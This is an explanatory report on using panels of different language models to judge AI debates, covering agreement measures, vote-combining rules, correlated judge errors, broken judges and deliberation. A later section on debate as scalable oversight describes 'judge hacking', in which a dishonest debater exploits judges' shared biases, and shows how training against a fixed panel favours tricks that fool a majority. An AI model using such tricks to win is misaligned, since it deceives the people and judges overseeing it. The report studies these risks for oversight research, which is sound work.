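# Panels of Different Language Models as Judges of AI Debates

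## How several models judge one debate

In a debate between language models, two or more models argue opposing positions over several turns. A judge model, which is a language model that takes no part in the debate, reads the transcript and gives a verdict. The verdict may be a winner, a score for each side, or a winner with a confidence level. Several judges that assess the same debate form a panel. In a mixed panel, the judges run on different underlying models, usually from different developers. In a single-model panel, they are all copies of one model, perhaps with different instructions.

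The argument for mixing models is that every model has quirks as a judge, and when only one judge has a particular quirk, the others will outvote it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that using Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge for the same matches changed both the debaters' win rates and the judge's accuracy. Whether voting corrects for such differences depends on how much the judges' quirks overlap and on what the debate is for.

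### What a verdict means

One purpose of debate is to find the true answer to a question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information, and the other agent loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and the judge can settle questions they couldn't answer alone. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be scarce, so they suggested training models to predict the judge's decision. Many later experiments simply use a language model as the judge.

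The other purpose is to test the debaters. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, had models argue over questions such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, with GPT-4 as judge, and ranked the models by their wins. No answer key exists for such a question. The verdict is about who argued better, and Moniri and colleagues concede that a weak judge will reward the debater who is good at convincing it over the one who is correct. (They add that human voters do the same.)

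A debater who argues brilliantly for a false answer should lose a debate meant to find the truth, but may deserve to win one judged as a contest. An experimenter can mark a truth-finding verdict right or wrong, but can only compare a contest verdict with the verdicts of other readers.

### One panel judgment, step by step

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists three biases of judge models: a preference for their own output, sensitivity to position, and a preference for certain styles. Most steps in a careful panel judgment are meant to remove one of these biases or a similar one. The jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) is a good example because it used most of these steps but skipped two. Ten models argued 60 three-round debates on six policy motions. Six judges read each debate: two copies each of QwQ-32B (from Alibaba's Qwen family), Google's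 Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek's chat model.

The debate has to finish before the models judge it, because a judge that stops as soon as the answer looks obvious will favour whichever agent spoke last. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks.

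The next step is to remove model names and any confidence the debaters stated from the transcript. A judge may defer to a model's reputation, so *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024), a system in which advocates argue for two competing answers before a jury, anonymises the advocates' texts. A judge may also trust the more confident speaker, although that confidence is nearly worthless as evidence. After every speech, Prasad and Nguyen asked their debaters for a private estimate of their chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening to 83.3% at the end, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides finished above 75%. The judges never saw these estimates, though they still saw any bluster in the speeches.

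Even with the debaters' names removed, a model may favour text written in a style like its own, which is why judges related to the debaters are sometimes excluded. Prasad and Nguyen did not exclude them. Two of their judges, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's chat model, were also among the ten debaters, and Google had two models in the pool. However, a strict rule would have left only two copies of DeepSeek to judge a debate between a Qwen model and a Google model, so the panel would no longer have been mixed. How strong self-preference is, and whether it extends to a whole model family, has to be measured.

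Moniri and colleagues ran every topic twice, swapping the debaters' roles, because one side of a question may be easier to argue and the judge may favour whoever speaks first or last. A model had to win both runs to take the topic. When the debaters are close, this leaves many topics without a winner. Llama-2-70b beat the much smaller Llama-2-7b on nine of 25 topics and lost none, but the other 16 had no winner. Another version avoids a second debate by showing the judge the same transcript with the order of the debaters reversed. This isolates the judge's bias towards a speaking position, but it works better for opening statements than for rebuttals, which make little sense before the speech they answer.

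Prasad and Nguyen gave each model a nearly equal number of debates on each side, but did not rerun each debate with the sides exchanged. The Opposition won 43 of the 60 debates, or 71.7%. The judging instructions list the Opposition second in every round, so the judges may have favoured it for having the last word. The motions may also have favoured it, and the design can't separate the two effects.

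Each judge then gives a verdict with reasons, working alone so that the judges don't follow one another. Persuasion seems to be a smaller part of that risk than one might expect. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that unanimity rose sharply when a panel of judges held one round of debate among its members. But asking each judge to reconsider without seeing the others' responses accounted for 79.6% of the rise, and showing the others' verdicts without their arguments brought that to 91.5%, so the arguments explained little of it. Measuring how much a panel disagreed therefore requires recording the first verdicts before anything else happens. The reasons are collected so that they can be audited. Of 500 juror rationales that Harrasse and colleagues checked, 94% referred to something in the transcript, which suggests that the jurors had read it but doesn't show that those reasons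 drove their verdicts.

The last step is the aggregation rule, which turns several verdicts into one decision. Harrasse and colleagues take a majority vote and break ties with a score that a presiding judge kept during the debate. Prasad and Nguyen added up the judges' confidences, and the side with the higher total won. Under the instructions, judges rated the winner's margin from 51 to 100, so four votes at the minimum (204) beat two at the maximum (200). The confidences could therefore only matter in the seven debates that split three to three.

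### Ways for judges to differ

"Diverse judges" can mean at least three things in this literature. The judges may run on different underlying models. They may run on one model but play different personas, as in Harrasse and colleagues' work, where the jurors include a retired professor of ethics and a technology entrepreneur, all running on GPT-4-Turbo. Or they may use different scoring criteria, with one judge marking evidence and another logic. A single judge can also apply several criteria. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) have one GPT-5-mini judge score each debater from 0 to 5 on eight criteria and add up the scores. If the model misunderstands an argument, the mistake can affect all eight scores. Some systems combine these types of diversity. MAJ-EVAL, which Yu (2025) reviews in *When AIs Judge AIs*, extracts criteria from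 documents in a field and builds a persona around each, such as a clinician who cares about accuracy.

In Harrasse and colleagues' tests, personas raised agreement with human judgments by 5.7 percentage points on subjective tasks such as writing and ethics, but by only 0.5 on coding, mathematics and factual questions. This would be expected if a persona shifts a model's emphasis without giving it new knowledge. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, found a similar limit when running a three-agent panel on one model, with roles such as advocate and domain expert, over six fact-checking benchmarks. The agents' errors were strongly correlated, and 49 of 120 held-out items stayed wrong whatever the prompts were. Only different models or different evidence have much chance of correcting errors like those.

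A panel that judges a debate is also different from judges who debate among themselves. The best-known example of judges debating is *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Two or more judges with different personas take turns discussing a pair of ordinary chatbot answers, which don't come from a debate, and a majority vote or an average settles the result. The judges in a group all used the same model, either GPT-4 or ChatGPT. Discussion raised accuracy against human annotators from 53.8% to 60.0% with ChatGPT and from 61.3% to 63.8% with GPT-4. On a set of 80 questions, those gains amount to five and two more correct judgments, respectively. When every judge had the same role description, discussion brought no real improvement over a single judge.

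Papers on judging panels use terms loosely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) groups ChatEval and independently voting panels together as "multi-agent judges". Harrasse and colleagues call their last stage "jury deliberation", though each juror scores alone. In this section, deliberation means a stage in which judges read one another's reasons before a final verdict. A panel can judge a debate with or without it. Bilgin and colleagues compare their scoring judge with an arrangement that has no outside judge, in which the debaters vote on the answer themselves.

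### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of debates on which two judges name the same winner. Moniri and colleagues had three student volunteers read 50 debates each. The students agreed with GPT-4 on 43, 41 and 38 of them, or 81.3% overall. But two judges who both lean towards one side will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each judge picks each side. Then

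κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two judges agree on 80 of 100 debates, and each picks the proposing side 70 times. If their verdicts were independent, both would pick the proposing side in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of debates and the opposing side in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so p_e, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each had picked the proposing side 90 times, p_e would be 0.82, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

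The same reasoning applies to Prasad and Nguyen's jury, which was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates. They rightly call this poor reliability. But six independent judges who each picked the Opposition 70% of the time would be unanimous in only about 12% of debates, so the jury agreed much more often than chance would predict. Some of the extra agreement presumably comes from having two copies of each model on the jury.

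Kappa measures agreement between judges, but judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found strong agreement among leading models that judged debates and traced part of it to shared model family. It also found that accuracy estimates based on the models' consensus did not reliably track the official scores.

Rank correlation applies when the verdicts are combined into a ranking of the competitors. Kendall's tau measures how often two rankings put each pair of competitors in the same order. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Moniri and colleagues ranked nine models, which makes 36 pairs, and report a distance of 0.0833 from the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on anonymous chatbot answers. That means three of the pairs were in the opposite order, or a tau of about 0.83. Rank correlation does not detect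 every error. Wrong verdicts on single debates can cancel out over a tournament, and a judge who marks every speech ten points too low still gets a perfect score.

### Where the panel idea came from

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the mixed panel. At the time, most evaluations used GPT-4 as the only judge. It was expensive and seemed to favor models from its own family, ranking another version of GPT-4 second when human votes ranked it fourth. Researchers had long pooled human annotators' judgments to even out individual errors and preferences, and Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere did the same with models. Their panel had three small models from different families: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each scored an answer without seeing the others' scores. The panel decided right-or-wrong questions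 by vote and averaged ratings from 1 to 5.

On three question-answering datasets, these were the kappas with human annotators:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel also came closer to Chatbot Arena's ranking than GPT-4 did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.778 against 0.667, and it cost a seventh to an eighth as much to run. On two sets of questions that take several steps of search, a version of HotpotQA and Bamboogle, the gap between the panel's scores and the human ones varied least overall from one tested model to the next, with a standard deviation of 2.2 against 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

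The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat overstates the panel's advantage. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was overthinking what amounted to matching an answer against a reference, and when they told it not to, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel beat its own best member, Haiku, by only 0.014 on that dataset, and Haiku alone did better on HotpotQA. The panel's advantage was consistency, since no single judge was best everywhere and nobody could know in advance which one to pick.

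Even so, the idea spread quickly. By 2025, developers using the software library described in *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) could set up a jury by listing model names. But none of Verga and colleagues' six datasets contained a debate. Their judges checked short answers against a reference or compared two chatbot replies, and none of the text they judged came from a model instructed to persuade them.

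## Rules for combining verdicts, and when more judges help

The case for adding judges rests on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a debate has a right answer, that every judge has the same chance p of picking it, and that the judges err independently, so one judge's mistake says nothing about whether the next judge will make one. A majority of three is then right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

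p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judge is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the probability by this formula that a majority of three is right is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For five judges, the same count (five, four or three of them right) gives 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837.

To see why accuracy keeps rising, add two judges to a panel of 2m + 1. The newcomers change the result only if the old panel split by a single vote and both of them side with its minority. Sometimes that rescues a wrong verdict and sometimes it overturns a right one. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves

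gain = C(2m + 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) × (2p − 1)

where C(2m + 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m judges from 2m + 1. Only the last factor can be negative. Above 50%, every extra pair of judges helps, though each helps less than the pair before. Below 50%, every extra pair hurts: judges who are each right 40% of the time are right 35.2% of the time in threes and 31.7% in fives. That is a live possibility in a debate, where one side is trying to push the judges below 50%.

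Odd panels also need fewer judges for the same accuracy. If a coin toss breaks ties, a panel of six such judges is exactly as accurate as a panel of five.

The theorem applies only to debates that have a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes this reliance on "correctness facts" as the central philosophical commitment of such results. When models debate a question without a right answer, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, adding judges makes the verdict steadier because it depends less on which judges were chosen. The verdict also gets closer to what judges of that kind think on average, which may or may not be worth knowing.

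A 70% average can also conceal large differences between debates. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on two thirds of the debates and 30% of the time on the rest, where the wrong side has the better-sounding case. Each judge still averages 70%, but a panel of three is right 72.0% of the time and a panel of five 71.5%. A very large panel gets a debate right if a typical judge is right more than half the time on it, and wrong otherwise, so its accuracy falls to 66.7%, which is worse than one judge.

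### What shared mistakes cost

In that last example the judges err independently within each debate, but a hard debate trips all of them together, so across debates their errors are correlated (r is about 0.38). A simple formula gives the cost of correlation when a panel averages scores. Let each judge's error have variance σ², and let any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

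(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

An average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Six judges with r = 0.5 are worth 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7, independent judges, and three are worth 1.5. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so no number of judges with r = 0.5 is worth more than two independent ones. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, use the same formula and report correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between judges built on different models. The limit is therefore between 1.4 and 3.3 independent judges, which is why they use panels of three.

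The formula covers random error in an average, but not a bias that all the judges share. If every judge adds a point for long speeches, the average score for those speeches is also a point too high. The formula also doesn't directly give the accuracy of a vote. One way to calculate that is with the beta-binomial model. In this model, each debate has its own probability of being judged correctly, drawn from a distribution with mean p and a spread set by r, and each judge independently votes correctly with that probability. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, three judges are right 71.4% of the time and five are right 71.9% of the time, and accuracy approaches about 72.8% as the panel grows. Five judges are therefore only 1.9 points more accurate than one, compared with the 13.7 points predicted by the jury theorem.

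*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared the predictions of independent voting and the beta-binomial model with the real accuracy of single-model panels on two benchmarks of paired answers. The median error was 7.8 points on one benchmark and 9.3 on the other when assuming independence, but only 0.8 and 0.4 with the beta-binomial. The correlation used in the beta-binomial was estimated from the panels' own votes, so the close fit supports the model's form more than its ability to forecast accuracy. Panels of different models were also less accurate than independence predicts.

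Sometimes voting adds close to nothing. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, had 16 small open models check solutions to maths, science and general reasoning questions against a reference answer. They then tried all ten possible three-judge juries from the five best judges. Voting added 0.06 percentage points to the best single judge's 89.55%, and the standard error on a score like that is about 0.12 points.

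### The rules

Majority vote counts only the side each judge picked, so a judge who marks both debaters harshly does not skew the result. An odd number of judges should prevent ties, which is why Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used panels of three and seven models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In practice, one unreadable reply leaves a panel of three with two votes, which can tie. Laddha and colleagues record a tied jury as undefined, which is honest but leaves the debate without a winner.

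Summed confidence, the rule in Prasad and Nguyen's jury, picks the side with the larger total, so exact ties are rare. However, a judge that is 51% sure of B adds 51 points to B and none to A, even though it barely favors B. Averaging probabilities fixes this, because the same judge then counts as 0.51 for B and 0.49 for A. Subtracting 50 from every confidence before adding has the same effect.

Log-odds weighting comes from Bayes' rule. Start with even odds between A and B. If a judge who names A with confidence c is right with probability c, and the judges err independently, that verdict multiplies the odds on A by c / (1 − c). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

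score for A = Σ ln[c / (1 − c)] over judges for A − Σ ln[c / (1 − c)] over judges for B

A judge at 50% contributes nothing, one at 60% contributes 0.41 and one at 95% contributes 2.94. A judge at 100% contributes infinity and settles the debate alone, so anyone using the rule has to cap the confidences. An overconfident judge is a problem here, much as a lenient scorer is when combining scores. Replacing each confidence the judge states with how often that judge has been right when stating it corrects this. If judges give no confidences, each one's past accuracy can serve as c.

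When judges score both sides, say from 1 to 10, the natural quantity to combine is the margin, A's score minus B's. A judge's harshness cancels out of the margin because it lowers both scores equally. Differences in range still matter. A judge whose scores run from 2 to 10 affects the mean margin far more than one whose scores stay between 6 and 8, unless the experimenter first rescales each judge's margins to the same spread. Harshness also distorts comparisons of raw totals when different judges score different debates. Ties in the mean are uncommon on a fine scale. With whole-number scores, close debates will produce some zero margins, and the median margin will be zero more often than the mean.

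The median margin always gives the same winner as the majority vote when the panel has an odd number of judges and none of them scores a draw. Taking the median of each side's scores separately can give the win to the side that most judges scored lower. Suppose three judges score A and B at 9–8, 5–4 and 6–7. Two of the three prefer A, but A's median score is 6 and B's is 7, so B wins.

A panel with an even number of judges has two middle values, so the experimenter has to choose the lower, the upper or the point between them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tried both the lower and the upper median of four judges, and the median of three language models. None of these panels significantly beat the best single judge on any of the paper's test sets. On 83 answers that a separate judge, Jev, got wrong with high confidence, the median of the three language models matched Jev's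 wrong answer on 82. A median discards outlying verdicts, which in these cases would have been the correct ones.

The rules so far either treat judges alike or rely on the confidence they report. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) notes in passing. It starts with a provisional answer for every debate, usually the majority's. It then calculates how often each judge departs from those answers, recomputes the answers with more weight on the more reliable judges, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. It outputs a probability for each side, so ties are rare. Because it estimates errors in each direction separately, it can also detect that a judge favours the second speaker and give less weight to that judge's votes for that speaker.

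It sounds like magic, but with three judges the trick is visible. Let e be twice a judge's accuracy minus one, so that a coin-tosser has e = 0 and a perfect judge e = 1. If two judges err independently and are equally accurate whichever side is right, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their e values. Three judges give three products, and three products are enough to solve for three unknowns. (A panel that is always wrong together would fit just as well, so the method also assumes that most judges beat a coin.)

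Now suppose the first judge is right 80% of the time, and the other two are copies of one model that is right 60% of the time. The first judge agrees with each copy on 56% of debates, and the copies agree with each other on 100%. Solving the equations gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and 56% for the first judge. The method overestimates the copies' accuracy because they always agree with each other, and it will make a milder version of this error on any panel with two closely related models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* mentions a 2025 method called CARE that models the correlations between judges and cut aggregation error by up to 25%.

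Bradley-Terry ratings answer another question: which debaters are best over many debates. Each debater gets a strength s, and the model assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

A debater whose strength is 1 higher than an opponent's wins about 73% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. Draws usually count as half a win for each side, and a judge's harsh or lenient scoring has no effect because the calculation uses only who won. A debater who never loses gets an infinite rating unless the fit penalizes extreme values. An added term can account for the advantage of arguing one side. The Opposition won 43 of the 60 debates in Prasad and Nguyen's tournament, which for evenly matched debaters would be an advantage of ln(43/17), or 0.93, nearly as large as a strength gap of 1. If six judges rule on the same debate, with a correlation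 of 0.5 between judges, treating their verdicts as six independent matches makes the error bars on the verdicts about 1.9 times too narrow.

### Two confident judges against three doubtful ones

Suppose two judges back A with 95% confidence, and three back B with 55%, 60% and 60%. The rules split.

| Rule | Calculation | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2 votes for A, 3 for B | B |
| Median probability of A | middle of 0.40, 0.40, 0.45, 0.95, 0.95 is 0.45 | B |
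| Summed confidence | 190 for A, 175 for B | A |
| Mean probability of A | 3.15 / 5 = 0.63 | A |
| Log-odds | 5.89 for A, 1.01 for B | A |

The three rules that pick A give it different probabilities. The log-odds difference of 4.88 corresponds to odds of 131 to 1, or 99.2%, while the mean gives 63%. The 99.2% figure is justified only if judges who state 95% are right 95% of the time and the judges erred independently. If the two confident judges are copies of one model and should count as one vote, the figure drops to 87%. The mean requires weaker assumptions. It is the right answer for someone who thinks one of the five judges has read the debate properly but has no idea which.

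To prefer B, one has to believe that the judges' confidences carry almost no information. If every judge is right 70% of the time whatever number they state, only the votes matter, and a three-to-two majority makes B 70% likely. But if the doubtful judges' stated confidences are accurate, A is the better choice as long as the confident judges are right more than about 62% of the time, far less than the 95% they claim. The argument for using the median, which favors B, is a little different. The two judges at 95% may have misread the debate in a way that makes their numbers meaningless, and it is better to use a rule that doesn't let two such judges decide the result.

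In a study by Carro and colleagues, people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar science and technology and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Overall, 61.3% of their judgments were right. The 27.6% of judgments with a confidence of 85 or more were right 75.0% of the time, which implies that the rest were right about 56% of the time. Putting 75% and 56% into the log-odds rule gives A an 81% chance, so A is still the better bet with judges like these, but its chance is well below 99.2%.

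It is less clear whether judge models' confidence is as informative. When Carro and colleagues gave panels of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false background beliefs, judges in the minority had an average confidence of 81.5 when their belief was true and 78.7 when it was false. That gap is too small for weighting by confidence to help much. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters were also badly overconfident, though they were estimating their own chances of winning, and a judge with no stake in the debate may do better. Anyone who plans to weight a panel's votes by confidence should first check, on debates with known answers, that confident verdicts are right more often. Without that check, majority vote is safer, because a model that routinely reports high confidence can't outweigh the others.

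### One broken judge

A judge model can also fail outright by refusing to answer, giving everything the top mark, or replying in a format that the scoring program reads as zero. Acharya and colleagues found that unreadable replies made up 0.59% of the scores on one dataset and 3.38% on another. For the smallest model, the share was 33% on the harder dataset. Verga and colleagues averaged their panel's ratings, and *RoPoLL* argues that a single corrupted judge can bias such an average without limit, however large the panel.

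The proof is short. Let judge i fail with probability α_i, and let μ_i be the average score that judge gives when failing. The other scores are right on average, so with N judges and a true score y, the expected error of the panel's mean is

(1/N) × Σ α_i(μ_i − y)

If μ_i is unrestricted, one judge's failures can be arbitrarily far from the truth. Doubling the panel halves that judge's weight, but this doesn't help if its failures are also twice as far from the truth.

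On a scale from 1 to 10, no score can be more than 9 points from the truth, so one judge who always fails can shift the mean of N judges by at most 9/N points. That is 3 points on a panel of three, 1.8 on a panel of five and 1 on a panel of nine, so adding judges does help. For example, if the true score is 7, the broken judge always gives 1 and the others give 7, three judges average 5 and nine average 6.33. Acharya and colleagues bound the true scores in their set-up but let a corrupted judge return any number. A program that rejects scores outside the scale removes the unlimited case. Consistent with this, their method beat the mean by orders of magnitude when they injected scores far outside the range, and by about 19% when the corrupted scores stayed at the ends of the scale.

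A bigger panel doesn't reduce the bias from broken judges if their share stays the same. With a third of the judges broken, the mean score can be off by as much as 3 points at any panel size. Debates are often close, so even one broken judge can change the winner. If four judges each prefer A by one point and a broken fifth judge gives A 1 and B 10, the margins are +1, +1, +1, +1 and −9. The mean margin is −1, so B wins, and it would take ten sound judges to outweigh the broken one. The median margin is +1, so A wins with only four sound judges if the panel uses the median.

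RoPoLL's remedy is the geometric median. Each judge's scores form a point (a score for A and a score for B give a point on a plane), and the geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to those points. The algorithm starts at the mean, weights each judge by one over its distance from the current estimate, recomputes the weighted mean, and repeats. A distant judge loses influence with each pass. The estimate stays bounded as long as fewer than half the judges are corrupt, so a panel of three can tolerate one corrupt judge.

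Unlike taking the median of each score separately, the geometric median can catch a combination of scores that is strange only as a whole. In an example from Acharya and colleagues, the truth is 2.5 on both attributes, on a scale from 0 to 5, and a corrupted judge returns 0 and 5. Both scores are allowed, but the pair lies 3.54 from the truth. When each judge gives a single number, such as the margin, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median.

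A method that estimates two scores well can still choose the wrong winner. The three judges from before scored the debate 9–8, 5–4 and 6–7. The point with the smallest total distance to these scores is 6–7, so the geometric median adopts the scores of the one judge who preferred B. For picking a winner, the median of the margins is simpler and safer. It is less precise than the mean when no judge is faulty. If three judges have bell-shaped errors, their median has about a third more variance than their mean. Acharya and colleagues likewise report that plain averaging is best against pure noise.

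### Whether judges should exchange reasons first

Every rule above combines fixed verdicts. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that judges do better if they first read one another's reasons and revise. They call this debate among judges, but this report uses the term deliberation. Their judges answer separately, then see all the answers and respond again, until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. A majority vote settles any remaining disagreement.

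In the proof, each judge holds beliefs about which "concept", or reading of the task, is the true one, and updates them by Bayes' rule after seeing the other responses. It assumes that

- the true concept makes a right answer more likely than any other concept does, and also fits the task better;
- no judge gives the true concept zero probability at the start;
- once the concept is fixed, the responses are independent of one another;
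- at least one opening response is more likely under the true concept than under any rival.

The first theorem is that one such response raises the judges' expected accuracy in the next round. The second, which applies the first repeatedly, is that the final verdict is more accurate than a majority vote on the opening verdicts.

Both steps have a gap. One good response raises the odds of the true concept if the other responses stay the same, but the theorem compares any set that contains a good response with any set that doesn't. Suppose one judge's reasons favour the truth two to one, and six judges' reasons favour the same wrong concept two to one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the truth by 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1/32, whereas seven judges whose reasons favour neither concept would leave the odds unchanged.

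The second gap is that Hu and colleagues treat the accuracy of the opening majority vote, which deliberation has to beat, as roughly the average accuracy of one judge, and call the difference minor. By the jury theorem, if seven independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87.4% of the time, so showing that deliberation lifts the average judge above 70% doesn't show that it beats the opening vote. The difference is minor when the judges make the same mistakes, but the proof requires their responses to be independent. Hu and colleagues concede that independence may fail if judges copy or refer to one another, and deliberation is meant to have judges refer to one another.

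In each experiment, seven copies of a single model judged questions and paired answers (not debates) from six benchmarks. Deliberation beat majority vote in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 77.75% to 81.83% on LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. The largest difference was a loss for deliberation, from 81.80% to 74.00%, with Llama-3.1-8B on questions about sport. Most of the gaps are no bigger than the standard errors of two to four points. On another benchmark, the seven judges had mostly converged by the second round and were either all right or all wrong, so the final vote was close to one judge's opinion.

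Deliberation has worked less well in other studies. When Laddha and colleagues had three judges criticise one another's verdicts, accuracy fell in every configuration. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, found that discussion amplified the judges' biases after the first exchange and that the biases then persisted. In Carro and colleagues' tests, deliberation helped seven-judge panels of different models and slightly hurt panels made up of copies of one model. This fits the Bayesian picture if different models bring different reasons and copies mainly repeat the same one. So deliberation can beat a vote, but Hu and colleagues haven't proved that it generally does.

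### Juries against a debater who knows the judge

Random error is easier to handle than systematic error, since enough independent judges will average it away. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point for debate. In the schemes it describes, a hard question is broken down into a tree of smaller ones, people answer only the questions at the ends of the branches, and debate lets them skip most of the tree. If people reliably get some kinds of small question wrong, a dishonest debater can try to steer the debate towards one of those.

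In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata study judge hacking, which means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's biases. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries may reduce the risk. The argument is theoretical and depends on the juries actually being diverse.

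Majority voting can amplify a bias that the judges share. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read model-written debates about who committed a crime in a detective story. Jargon, fallacies, padding and anchoring (fixing the reader on an early piece of information) moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Speaking order mattered more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If five such people voted independently, the majority would be right 73% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second, so voting would widen the gap from 22 points to about 40. Swapping which side speaks first would deal with the order bias but not with the effect of jargon.

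Now suppose the judges have different blind spots, and a debater finds a trick that always fools some of them but doesn't affect the others' accuracy. The table compares the majority verdict of five judges with the verdict of one judge drawn at random from the same five, when the judges who aren't fooled are right 70% or 90% of the time.

| Judges fooled | One judge, 70% | Majority, 70% | One judge, 90% | Majority, 90% |
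|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 70% | 84% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 of 5 | 56% | 65% | 72% | 95% |
| 2 of 5 | 42% | 34% | 54% | 73% |
| 3 of 5 | 28% | 0% | 36% | 0% |

A jury of five helps against a trick that fools only one of its judges. A debater trained against that judge would win every time if it judged alone, but wins 35% of the time against the jury, or 5% if the other judges are good. If the trick fools two judges, the jury still helps when the other three are very accurate, but hurts when they are only decent. If it fools three, the jury is always wrong, and picking one judge at random would be better.

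The argument therefore assumes that a typical trick fools well under half the panel and that the remaining judges are strong. Training makes the first assumption less likely to hold. A debater rewarded for beating a fixed panel of five wins more often with each extra judge it fools, and always wins once it fools three, so the reward favours tricks that work on a majority.

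## How far different models share errors and favour their own kind

A panel can outvote a trick or an honest mistake only if most of its judges don't fall for it. To measure how often judge models fail together, researchers give them the same items, check their verdicts against an answer key, and see whether they get the same ones wrong. They have mostly done this with short inference questions, conference papers, chatbot answers and plans for using software tools, not with debates. In a debate, an opponent's rebuttal might expose a mistake that every judge would otherwise have made, but a skilful speech might lead them all into the same mistake. An error correlation measured on other material is a reasonable first guess for a debate panel, but it could be too high or too low.

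Agreement between models is easier to measure than shared error, but it can mislead, because models also agree when they are right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When the models checked whether a review had caught an error that the experimenters had planted in a paper, their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When they judged whether a reviewer's complaint about an unaltered paper was sound, the correlations were 0.32 to 0.58. The models could look up the planted errors in a record, so they presumably agreed on those because they were right.

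### Nine judges worth about two votes

The most direct measurement comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, the judge reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label was treated as the correct answer.

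On the first dataset, the judges were each wrong on 28% to 36% of items. The errors of any two judges correlated at 0.391 on average, with a range from 0.16 to 0.60 across the 36 pairs. Putting the average into the effective-number formula gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

so the nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Three judges with the same correlation are worth 1.7, which means that the other six add half a vote between them. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. A fourth test, in which the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, gave 2.0. That task is the closest of the four to picking the winner of a debate.

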